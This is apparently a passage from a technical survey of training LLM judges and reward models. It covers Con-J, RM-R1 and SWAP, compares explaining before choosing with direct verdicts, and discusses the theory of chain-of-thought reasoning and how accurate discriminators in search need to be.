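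The judge Con-J is trained on explanations it writes itself, without an outside teacher. In the published version of *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on pairs of answers that people had labelled: about 120,000 from creative writing, 50,000 from maths and 50,000 from code. For each pair, the model writes eight judgments, each an explanation followed by a choice, and the researchers match right judgments with wrong ones to create up to four training examples.

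Often all eight judgments agree, which leaves nothing to contrast. So they also prompt the model twice with a hint, once saying that the better answer is better and once saying that the worse one is. On the prism question, the false hint would produce a defence of the answer 5. The loss for each matched pair of judgments is

A judge model can also generate its own training explanations. For a prompt p containing a question and two candidate answers, the model samples several judgments, each with an explanation and a choice. Training then pairs a judgment j⁺ whose choice matches the known preference with a judgment j⁻ whose choice does not, and minimizes the direct preference optimization loss −log σ( η · [ log( π(j⁺ | p) / π₀(j⁺ | p) ) − log( π(j⁻ | p) / π₀(j⁻ | p) ) ] ), where π is the judge being trained, π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and η is a positive scaling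 constant.

Here p is the prompt, j⁺ the right judgment, j⁻ the wrong one, π the judge in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the model it started from, η a constant and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as π makes j⁺ more probable and j⁻ less probable than π₀ does.

If both judgments open with the same words, those words add equal amounts to the two terms and cancel out. Plain imitation has no such cancellation. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" and its mirror image are both right for some pairs, so an imitator can pick up the shape of the sentence without learning when each version applies. Their accuracy figures, in percent, support this:

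| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen2-7B | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of right judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Preference training without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model trained on the same pairs | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Imitation added less than two points in every domain, similar to what Mahan and colleagues found with filtered explanations. A judge that already writes passable comparisons seems to learn little from more examples of its own successes.

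The hints added 11 points in creative writing and nearly 8 in maths, and they don't seem to have hurt Con-J on unfamiliar data. Ye and colleagues trained a public version on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 labelled pairs, after removing any prompts that also appeared in their tests. It averaged 86.5% across the four parts of RewardBench, up from 69.7% for the untrained model. The hints may have done no harm because Con-J's justifications come in opposed pairs. Both justifications in a pair read like arguments for a known conclusion, so preference training is unlikely to reinforce that style.

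Ye and colleagues also trained a version of their judge that outputs only its choice, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the version that explains its choices. They suggest that the candidate answers already contain the reasoning a judge needs. Explanations did help when the training data was misleading. In one test, GPT-4o padded the better answer in every training pair with a restatement of its own content, so that a judge could identify the better answer by its length. On ordinary test pairs where the better answer was shorter, the judge that explained its choices scored 58.7%, compared with 47.1% for the one that didn't.

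Their scalar models also isolate the effect of comparing answers. One version scored each answer alone and another read both together, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points in all three domains. At least on this data, seeing the answers side by side made almost no difference to the accuracy of a judge that wrote no text.

In a similar test of explaining, Mahan and colleagues compared a judge trained only to choose with one trained on preferences among its own explanations. The table gives percent accuracy.

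| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained, explaining | Trained, choice only | Trained, explaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 67.8 | 73–74 | 73.9 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| UltraInteract | Held-out UltraInteract | 68.8 | about 94 | 90.2 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning part | 76.6 | 70.8 | 87.2 |

On familiar data, the explaining judge did as well as the choice-only judge or slightly worse. It did better on new data, but its three-point gain in the second row depends on a majority vote over 32 explanations, which alone added 3.8 points. With a single explanation, its advantage over the choice-only judge would disappear. The gain also came mostly from safety questions.

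The last row is stronger evidence. Training on choices alone made the judge worse than the untrained model at reasoning pairs from another source, while training with explanations made it much better. The 16-point gap is too large to be due to voting. The judge trained with explanations did slightly worse on the rest of RewardBench, scoring 75.0% against 78.0% for the untrained model.

### Copying a teacher, then reinforcement learning

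*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two teachers and much more practice. It started from Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its pairs came mostly from a later release of the Skywork collection, with additional code and maths.

Before training, they found that in one source, about 30% of Skywork, every rejected answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn and no accepted answer did. A judge could have learned to choose correctly by looking for the marker, and no filter on outcomes would have caught the problem, since every choice made this way would have been right. They removed the whole source.

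For RM-R1's copying stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote explanations for about 8,700 pairs. Roughly a quarter of the explanations reached the wrong choice, mainly on harder chat questions. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each wrong explanation and the right answer, and o3 wrote a corrected explanation. RM-R1 combines filtering with a revealed label, as an early draft of SWAP did.

Reinforcement learning then used 64,000 pairs. For chat questions, the prompt tells the judge to write its own weighted criteria and apply them to both answers. For maths or code, it tells the judge to solve the problem first. The judge writes seven explanations for each pair, and the training method weights each one by subtracting the pair's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If five of the seven choices are right, each right explanation gets a weight of about +0.6 and each wrong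 one about −1.6, so the rarer outcome counts for more. If all seven choices are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Con-J uses hints to avoid this problem.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of training the 32-billion-parameter model. RMB, the last benchmark in the table, tests helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of realistic situations.

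| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Copied explanations, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Choices only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Copied explanations, then choices only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Copied explanations, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The first two rows nearly provide the control that SWAP lacks, because they use the same pairs and labels and differ only in the explanations. Adding explanations raised scores by 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. After the model had learned to copy the explanations, further training on choices alone eliminated the gain on RMB, while reinforcement learning kept it and added a little more. These rows still don't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the teachers' knowledge, since the copied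 text contains Claude's criteria and solutions. Separating them would require bootstrapped explanations for the same 9,000 pairs.

A second experiment partly fills the gap by leaving out the teachers. On RewardBench, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, better instructions in the prompt raised it to 90.8%, and adding the copied explanations raised it to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning and the better prompt thus produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained, although Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The copied explanations helped most on easy chat questions (+3.0) and slightly lowered reasoning scores (−1.1). Copying also mattered least on RewardBench in the table above, so the teachers may have contributed more on RMB.

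Copying explanations before reinforcement learning had other benefits. With the 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning from scratch became unstable near the end and the reward fell sharply, while training after copying improved smoothly. The judges' criteria also differed. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, a judge trained without copying gave relevance a weight of 40%, never mentioned accuracy, and chose a list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. RM-R1, trained with copying, gave accuracy the highest weight, identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the other list.

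### Right choices for bad reasons

Like SWAP's filter, preference training and this kind of reinforcement learning accept lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that binary decisions would yield many poor explanations.

Repeated sampling makes the problem worse because it fills the training set with lucky guesses on the pairs the judge can't assess. If a judge guesses at random between two answers, the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes the filter is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or over 99%. In STaR, sampling more randomly to collect more right answers produced worse models than filtering alone. On addition problems, the written working became nonsensical.

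Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. They had Llama 2 7B answer yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts. The final answer was right in 59% of the solutions. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, found valid reasoning in only 19% of the solutions with right answers.

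Guessing alone would not make the figure that low. If the model could answer a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would be right k + (1 − k)/2 of the time. A score of 59% implies that k is 18%, so about 31% of the right answers would not be guesses, which is 12 points above the observed figure. GPT-4's strictness may explain some of that gap, though when the researchers reread 100 of the StrategyQA solutions it had rejected, they found errors in all but three. More likely, the model often reaches the right answer without guessing but writes a poor argument for it.

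StrategyQA solutions answer a question instead of comparing two candidates, and Llama 2 was a weak model even in 2024. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of explanation quality on judges more directly. They had GPT-4o grade 9,050 of Con-J's maths explanations that had ended in the right choice, and 65% received full marks for both correctness and agreement with the choice. They then trained one judge on 3,181 of these high-scoring explanations, and it scored 67.6%. Another judge, trained on the 3,181 explanations that fell short, scored 64.3%. Training on better explanations seems to improve a judge's choices, although the low-scoring explanations may also have come from harder pairs.

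A filter that checks only whether the judge chose the right answer can keep a flawed explanation, as one of Con-J's own judgments shows. The problem was to find how much soldiers must build on each of the two remaining days to finish a 2,000-metre line, after building 350 metres a day for three days. One answer contained a subtraction error and gave 700 metres, while the other gave the correct 475. Con-J chose 475, but its explanation called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention the subtraction.

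Kawabata and Sugawara have the model compare its own explanations. The model writes several solutions to each training question, and the researchers enter eight with the right answer in a knockout tournament. In each match, the model reads two explanations, writes which is better supported and more logical, and then chooses one. It does this five times, alternating the order of the two explanations, and the one chosen most often wins. A tournament takes seven matches, or 35 comparisons per question. The winning solution becomes a positive example for training a verifier, a model that scores finished solutions.

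In the test, each verifier chose from five solutions, only one of which had both a right answer and valid reasoning. The table shows the percentage of the time each verifier chose that solution. Random guessing would give 20%.

| How the positive examples were chosen | ARC-Challenge (science) | DROP (reading) | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answer only | 38.9 | 36.0 | 30.1 |
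| Right answer, then highest score from 1 to 5 | 45.0 | 40.7 | 30.4 |
| Right answer, then the tournament | 53.1 | 40.9 | 39.0 |

The same model did the scoring and the comparing, so the last two rows are a fairly clean test of the two methods. Comparing was clearly better on two of the datasets and no better on DROP. But better reasoning in the training data improved final answers only slightly. When the verifiers chose among ordinary samples, the tournament raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

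When Kawabata and Sugawara increased the number of candidates from 4 to 64, or the number of comparisons per match from 3 to 20, the winning explanations got longer and the verifiers got worse at finding valid ones. The model slightly preferred long text, and every extra round was another chance for the result to depend on length.

### What a stronger teacher adds and passes on

A stronger teacher should find the real difference between two answers more often, so fewer of the explanations that pass the filter should have reached the right choice by luck. To test whether this helps the student, Mahan and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on filtered explanations. They varied the source of the explanations in the first round, and the student wrote its own in later rounds. Each cell gives accuracy on UltraFeedback, then on RewardBench. Before this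 training, the model scored 67.8 on UltraFeedback and 77.8 on RewardBench.

| Writer of the first explanations | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student itself | 68.6 / 77.3 | 67.7 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters | 70.5 / 77.1 | 70.1 / 68.8 | 69.6 / 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 / 69.6 | 68.6 / 75.6 | 71.7 / 78.3 |

Training the student on GPT-4's explanations at first made it worse than no training, by five points on UltraFeedback and eight on RewardBench. The scores stayed just as low (62.6 and 70.5) when GPT-4 wrote all of the training explanations. After two rounds of training on its own explanations, the student that had started with GPT-4's became the best of the three. Explanations from the larger Llama model, whose style is presumably closer to the student's, improved the UltraFeedback score immediately, but the student trained on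 them then lost 14 points on RewardBench.

Teacher strength alone clearly doesn't predict the result here. The fall in the second row is hard to explain and may be partly noise. The GPT-4 row fits the suspicion that a student can't make good use of explanations unlike its own until it has been trained on its own outputs. RM-R1 also starts with copying and then trains students on their own outputs, though its students improved from copying alone.

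Teacher models also have biases. Chen and colleagues noticed that Claude did well on easier questions and gave weight to safety, while o3 did better on hard questions but tended to favor helpfulness at the expense of safety. They therefore had Claude write explanations first and used o3 only where Claude failed. A judge trained only on o3's explanations might have learned to accept harmful answers if they were useful, much as SWAP's discriminator could have learned GPT-4o's tendency to pick the first option. A filter would remove explanations affected by such a bias only where the bias led to a wrong choice.

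The kind of text a teacher model writes may matter as much as how strong the teacher is. Chen and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen models that had already learned from 800,000 examples by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long general reasoning. On RM-Bench, which has many maths and code questions, the resulting 32-billion-parameter judge scored 83.9%, compared with 79.1% for the judge that had copied Claude and o3. On RMB it scored lower, at 69.8% compared with 73.0%. At seven billion parameters, the gap on RMB was much larger, 55.1% compared with 66.4%.

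## Theory: why explaining first could help or harm a choice

Explaining before choosing helped some of the trained judges a great deal on unfamiliar reasoning problems and made no clear difference elsewhere. Either result is possible in theory, because the quality of an explain-first judge's choice depends on the explanation it happens to write.

### A sum over possible explanations

An explain-first judge could write many different explanations E for the same input x, so the probability of a given choice is

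P(choice | x) = Σ P(E | x) · P(choice | E, x),

where the sum runs over all possible explanations. For each one, multiply the probability that the judge writes it by the probability that the judge then makes this choice, and add up the results. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats reasoning models in the same way, with the written reasoning as a hidden step between question and answer.

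In the prism problem, one answer divides 96 by 16 correctly and the other gets 5. A judge might write a sound explanation, one that finds the division error, 60% of the time and then choose correctly in 95% of those cases. If it chose correctly after only 15% of its unsound explanations, its accuracy on this pair would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 63%. Choosing correctly after every sound explanation would raise this to 66%, while increasing the share of sound explanations from 60% to 70% would raise it to 71%.

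The judge can also write several explanations and return the majority choice. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows formally that such a vote picks the answer with the highest estimated probability, so voting estimates the sum above for each answer and picks the larger. With five independent samples, the judge is right about 73% of the time. But if only 37.5% of its explanations are sound, one sample is right 45% of the time and a vote of five is right only about 41% of the time. Voting breaks even in this example when 43.75% of explanations are sound, because the judge is then right exactly half the time.

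The table gives percent accuracy on one pair of each kind and the average for a test set with equal numbers of both.

| Explanations per pair | Easier pair | Harder pair | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 | 45 | 54 |
| 5 | 73 | 41 | 57 |
| 21 | 89 | 32 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A modest number of votes helps on average here, but a very large number gives worse results than a single explanation. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced this kind of voting, recommended starting with five or ten samples because accuracy usually levels off quickly.

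If a judge were perfectly consistent, explaining first would change nothing on average, because the rules of probability imply that averaging over all the explanations gives the probability of the choice without any explanation. But a language model computes a direct verdict without writing any of the explanations, so the two probabilities can differ. Any difference in average accuracy comes from this inconsistency, which can raise or lower accuracy.

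### Why the explanation has to come first

If the judge gives its verdict first, the probability of the whole output is P(choice | x) · P(E | x, choice). Summed over all possible explanations E, the second factor equals one, so the probability of the choice is the same as for a direct verdict. The judge could retract its verdict during the explanation and give a new one, which would then come after an explanation.

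*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested prompting models to write their reasoning only after the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that explanations written after an answer can also be false in ways the model can detect. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, and over 95% of the replies began with "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 once denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When they showed each model its own false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

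GPT-4 averaged 17% correct and ChatGPT 40% without being asked to think step by step first. With that instruction, the models got every question about US senators right, at least 90% of those on prime numbers and at least 70% of those on chains of flights. Part of this gain may have come from removing a habit of answering one way, since all the questions in each set had the same right answer. A model that couldn't work out the answers and guessed evenly between the two options would have scored 50%.

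### More steps of computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A judge that gives its verdict directly has to compute it in one pass through those layers. If it writes 200 tokens first, it makes 200 more passes, and each can use the tokens already written.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what written reasoning adds to the problems a transformer can solve. Without it, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if a circuit of reasonable size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, can solve it in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Such a circuit can do a lot of work in parallel but can't run a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The table shows how the limit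 changes with the length of the written reasoning, where n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All that take linear time, none that need more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly those that take polynomial time |

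*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved the main results for transformers that write before answering. In the proofs for the last row, the transformer imitates a simple computer and uses its tokens to record every step. These proofs also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it, so the gap between the first row and the last is not certain.

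Suppose a judge is comparing two answers to one of the flight questions, and they disagree about whether a series of one-way flights leads from city B to city E. The judge has to trace the routes, a problem that is probably outside TC⁰. Writing down each city it reaches gives it a way to do so. Filler wouldn't help. When *Chain-of-Thought Prompting* had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy stayed at about the baseline. A comparison that uses 200 tokens to praise one answer's clarity wouldn't help the judge trace the routes either.

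The argument is weaker when the candidates show all their working, because a transformer can check every line of a complete solution against the previous line at the same time. This fits the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that the candidate answers already contain the reasoning a judge needs. Extra serial steps should matter more when candidates skip steps or state only a result. The theorems also concern what some transformer could compute on ever longer inputs. A trained judge may compute much less with its tokens, or may handle a short problem in one pass.

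### Judging a specific error

Once the judge has written that Answer 2 gives 96 / 16 as 5, choosing is easy. The judge has replaced the broad question of which answer is better with the narrow question of whether this division is wrong.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that the narrow question is easier. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to judge solutions to research-level maths problems. When it judged whole solutions, it had a 68% chance of rating an invalid one as more suspect than a valid one. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it had a 90% chance of rating a real, serious error above a false or minor one. The two figures come from different sets of items, so the gap only roughly measures the benefit.

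Their complete system is a more practical test. It first searches the solution and its parts for possible errors, then checks each one separately. With a cutoff that discarded no more than 5% of the valid solutions, it rejected 58% of the invalid ones, compared with 36% for a vote among verdicts on the whole solution. Adding more votes had stopped helping, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

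An explain-first judge gets only part of this benefit, because it proposes an error and accepts it in the same text. Nie and colleagues added the separate check because a broad search also turns up errors that don't exist.

### Committing to one explanation

Wang, Zhang and Choi describe a drawback of explaining first, which they call sharpening, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). A judge that starts out uncertain loses that uncertainty as it follows one line of reasoning. They found that verdicts become less spread out after an explanation.

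In the prism example, suppose a direct verdict would also give the right answer a probability of 63%. The judge could then be right every time on this pair by returning the more probable choice. If it samples one explanation instead, it is right only 63% of the time. After an unsound explanation, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 85%, which will mislead anyone who reads that number as confidence.

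Entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, can measure the loss. It is 1 bit for an even split between two choices and 0 for certainty. A 63 to 37 split has 0.95 bits. After a sound explanation the split is 95 to 5, or 0.29 bits, and after an unsound one it is 15 to 85, or 0.61 bits. The average entropy after an explanation is 0.42 bits, so explaining removes more than half of the uncertainty on average, even though 40% of explanations are unsound.

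Any explanation that influences the verdict reduces its entropy on average, so some sharpening is unavoidable. Sharpening helps when the reasoning is usually right, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved numerical reasoning. It hurts when the judge's initial preference, which averaged many weak signals, was a better guide than the one argument it wrote down.

### Inventing an error

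An explanation can also add false information. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could have misled the people relying on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges that write a plausible derivation to support the wrong verdict, sometimes rejecting a correct answer.

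A longer search gives a judge more chances to invent an error. If the chance is 2% at each step, the judge will invent at least one error in a correct 20-step solution 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Stronger judges seem to invent fewer errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), small models often rejected correct proofs for no good reason. When GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected proofs labelled correct, they had usually found a serious error that the human annotators had missed.

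Explaining first doesn't prevent an early commitment either, since the judge can commit to a false statement in its first sentence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' flight questions, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had two, then invented a third to match. Even with step-by-step reasoning, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims of this kind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know and believe, and found that the models often started from one of the options offered and then tried to justify it. When a judge does this, writing the explanation makes it more confident without adding any information.

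### A parallel in psychology

People can also choose worse after giving reasons. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams, and those who first analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters. Their correlation with the experts was 0.11, against 0.55 for the other students, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The article also points out that most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams and may have misremembered them. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) found no significant difference when people gave reasons before rating their options. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six tasks that people do worse at when they think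 in words. Models clearly did worse with reasoning on three of them. GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% at telling whether a string of letters followed the hidden pattern in a set of examples. But most models improved with reasoning on the task most like judging, which was choosing the best of four apartments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 50% to 62% on the closest choices. The best apartment was defined as the one with the highest total of ratings for its features, which favours a model that writes out a sum, so the result is weak evidence about choices that are a matter of taste.

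### What experiments should find

If these arguments are right, explaining first should help most in maths, code and logic, where a judge can find the decisive error by working through the problem. Liu, Geng and colleagues cite a large analysis of earlier studies in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems.

Even when a question has a right answer, explaining first may not help if the model can already find that answer in one pass. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning before answering made Qwen3.6-27B worse on some of these tests and barely changed Gemma4-31B's results on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Judges should therefore gain most on pairs that are too hard for a direct verdict but that a careful written check can still resolve.

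When the choice is a matter of taste, as between two poems, there may be no error to find. Most readers prefer one poem for many small reasons, and a written comparison has to pick out a few of them. Explaining first should then improve accuracy little or reduce it. If accuracy falls, averaging the verdicts from many explanations would help to identify the cause. If averaging restores accuracy, the problem was committing to one explanation. If it doesn't, the reasons were leading the judge to the wrong choice.

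## Tests inside search systems: comparing, scoring and explaining

SWAP's main tests are in maths, logic and code, where explaining first should help most. The table gives the percent accuracy that Xiong and colleagues reported with Llama 3 8B, and the number of tokens each method generated per GSM8K problem. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH. In FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises, and ReClor has multiple-choice questions about short arguments. Tree of Thoughts and RAP are earlier search methods that prompt one model to both propose and judge steps.

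| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | FOLIO | ReClor | Tokens (GSM8K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step-by-step answer | 76.9 | 27.8 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 170 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 87.3 | 30.6 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 5,200 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 83.0 | 25.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 10,800 |
| RAP | 86.2 | 26.2 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 18,600 |
| Process reward model choosing from 32 answers | 90.2 | 33.4 | – | – | – |
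| SWAP without planning | 80.1 | 32.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 310 |
| SWAP | 92.6 | 43.2 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 12,400 |

SWAP without planning keeps the trained generator and the entailment graphs but leaves out the search and the discriminator. Adding them raised accuracy by 12.5 points on GSM8K, 11.2 on MATH500 and 6.6 on each of the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. On GSM8K, the full system also used 40 times as many tokens. That count includes only the tokens the models write, not the notes and candidates the discriminator has to read for every comparison.

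The majority vote used 32 solutions from ordinary Llama 3, which makes it a weaker baseline than a vote over solutions from SWAP's own generator. Generating 32 solutions that way would take about 9,900 tokens, fewer than the search uses. Voting added 10.4 points to ordinary Llama 3 on GSM8K, and a similar gain for SWAP's generator would bring it to about 90%, close to the full system. On MATH500, voting added only 2.8 points, so the search probably has a real advantage there.

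Models can also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Xiong and colleagues checked 100 FOLIO problems by hand and found that SWAP answered 81 correctly but built a fully correct entailment graph for only 68, so at least 13 correct answers came with a flawed graph.

### Replacing SWAP's discriminator

The process reward model in the table isn't a fair test of the discriminator, because it chose from finished solutions by a different generator, with no search over steps. The first version of the SWAP paper, from October 2024, has a closer test, in which Xiong and colleagues replaced the discriminator's contrastive ranking with a process reward model inside SWAP. Accuracy fell on all six benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, with the largest drop on MATH (from 42.3% to 39.1%). Removing the discriminator altogether lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 5.2 points.

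The largest loss from replacing contrastive ranking with a process reward model was smaller than the smallest loss from removing it, so on every benchmark the process reward model did worse than contrastive ranking but better than no replacement. The 3.2-point loss on MATH is unlikely to be chance, because it amounts to 160 of the test set's 5,000 problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a loss in the same range would be three to five problems.

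Replacing SWAP's discriminator with a process reward model removes the comparison and the explanation at the same time. It also removes much of what the discriminator learned from GPT-4o, because a process reward model can't imitate written comparisons.

The 3.2-point gain on MATH is the net effect of all these changes. Comparing might have produced the whole gain, with the explanations adding nothing. Or comparing might have added five points and the explanations removed nearly two, if they sometimes led the discriminator to reject a good choice. The result supports contrastive ranking as a package, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, or even that they did no harm. Neither version's ablation table includes the control needed to test this, which is the same discriminator without explanations.

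The published version drops the process reward model from its ablations and tests other parts of the system. Removing the notes on common errors lowered scores by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Predicting each next state without the extra round of sampling and selection lowered them by 1.2 to 4.8 points, but that change removes the additional candidates as well as the discriminator's choice among them. Removing the method that makes candidates differ lowered scores by 2.5 to 6.4 points. The two versions have different baselines, so these losses aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the variety of the candidates seems to matter at least as much as how the discriminator ranks them.

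### Comparing without a written explanation

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested comparison more directly, using judges that had little room to explain. The material was 2,046 short texts about a simulated lunar lander. Each text describes what the lander did from some moment until the end of the episode, including its position, speed, tilt and engine use. Judging these texts resembles judging simulated continuations in a search, though the task is much simpler than a maths proof.

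Two Gemini models of different strength judged the texts by scoring each one from 0 to 10, choosing the better of two, or ranking a whole group. The instructions describing the goal were identical, the models had to answer in a fixed data format, and Yu set their reasoning to the minimum. A verdict counted as right if it agreed with the simulator's reward, and a tie counted as half right. The table gives percent accuracy on pairs.

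| Judge | Scoring each | Choosing between two | Ranking a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (stronger) | 55.3 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

Comparing was 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring, and every confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. The stronger model was slightly better than the weaker one at ranking texts but slightly worse at scoring them, because it gave more than a third of them a 9 and many others a 0.

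Many of the scoring errors were therefore ties. Flash gave equal scores in half of the pairs, and these ties contribute 25 points to its 55.3% accuracy even though it expressed no preference. The remaining 30.3 points come from the other half, so Flash was right about 61% of the time when its scores differed. The same calculation for Flash-Lite, which tied on 47% of pairs, gives 63%, close to its accuracy when ranking. The pairs with different scores were probably easier, so ties may not explain the whole gap between scoring and ranking, but a scale with more than 11 values might narrow it.

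The rarity of ties may also explain why Ye and colleagues found almost no benefit from showing two answers together to their scalar reward models. Those models had learned from labelled pairs and output continuous numbers, which rarely tie. An untrained judge that scores in whole numbers has more to gain from comparing answers because its scores tie more often.

The accuracy figures are low partly because the simulator's reward is a poor measure of the stated goal. When one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, the judges' rankings were always right. They agreed with the reward much less often when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and it missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly, a rule the instructions didn't mention.

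Yu then trained landers on the judge's rankings, now also requiring them to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the weaker judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. But in the first training runs every lander crashed in every episode. Early in training nearly every pair consisted of two crashes, and the texts didn't include the speeds that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With speeds added, the landers learned to aim left but landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% when trained with perfect comparisons. On pairs of similar crashes, the judge was still right only 53% of the time. A search system can have the same problem on a hard question, where most candidates are wrong and the discriminator has to recognise the least bad one.

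### How accurate a discriminator has to be

A gain of a few points in selection accuracy can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how accurate the discriminator already is. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), who are not the RM-R1 team, measured this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* using discriminators whose error rate they could set. The SWAP paper, which Ali Payani also worked on, cites their result as a reason to work on discrimination accuracy.

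Their generator, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and Python programs for GSM8K. They compared tree search with re-ranking, or best-of-N with five complete programs. A third method, repeated correction, usually did no better than re-ranking unless the discriminator was perfect.

The simulated discriminator starts from a true score s between 0 and 1, obtained by checking each program against the known answer. It returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. If τ is 0.9 and s is always 0 or 1, then in a pair with one right and one wrong program, the right one gets the higher score 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Breaking ties at random gives an accuracy of 90%.

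Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at every τ up to 0.8, then improved sharply and began to beat them at 0.9. The way the search scored steps probably contributed to this. It completed each partial program several times and gave the new step the highest score among the completions, so a single scoring mistake could make a bad step look good. If all five completions of a step are wrong, the chance that at least one gets a top score by mistake is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) when τ is 0.8 and 41% when τ is 0.9.

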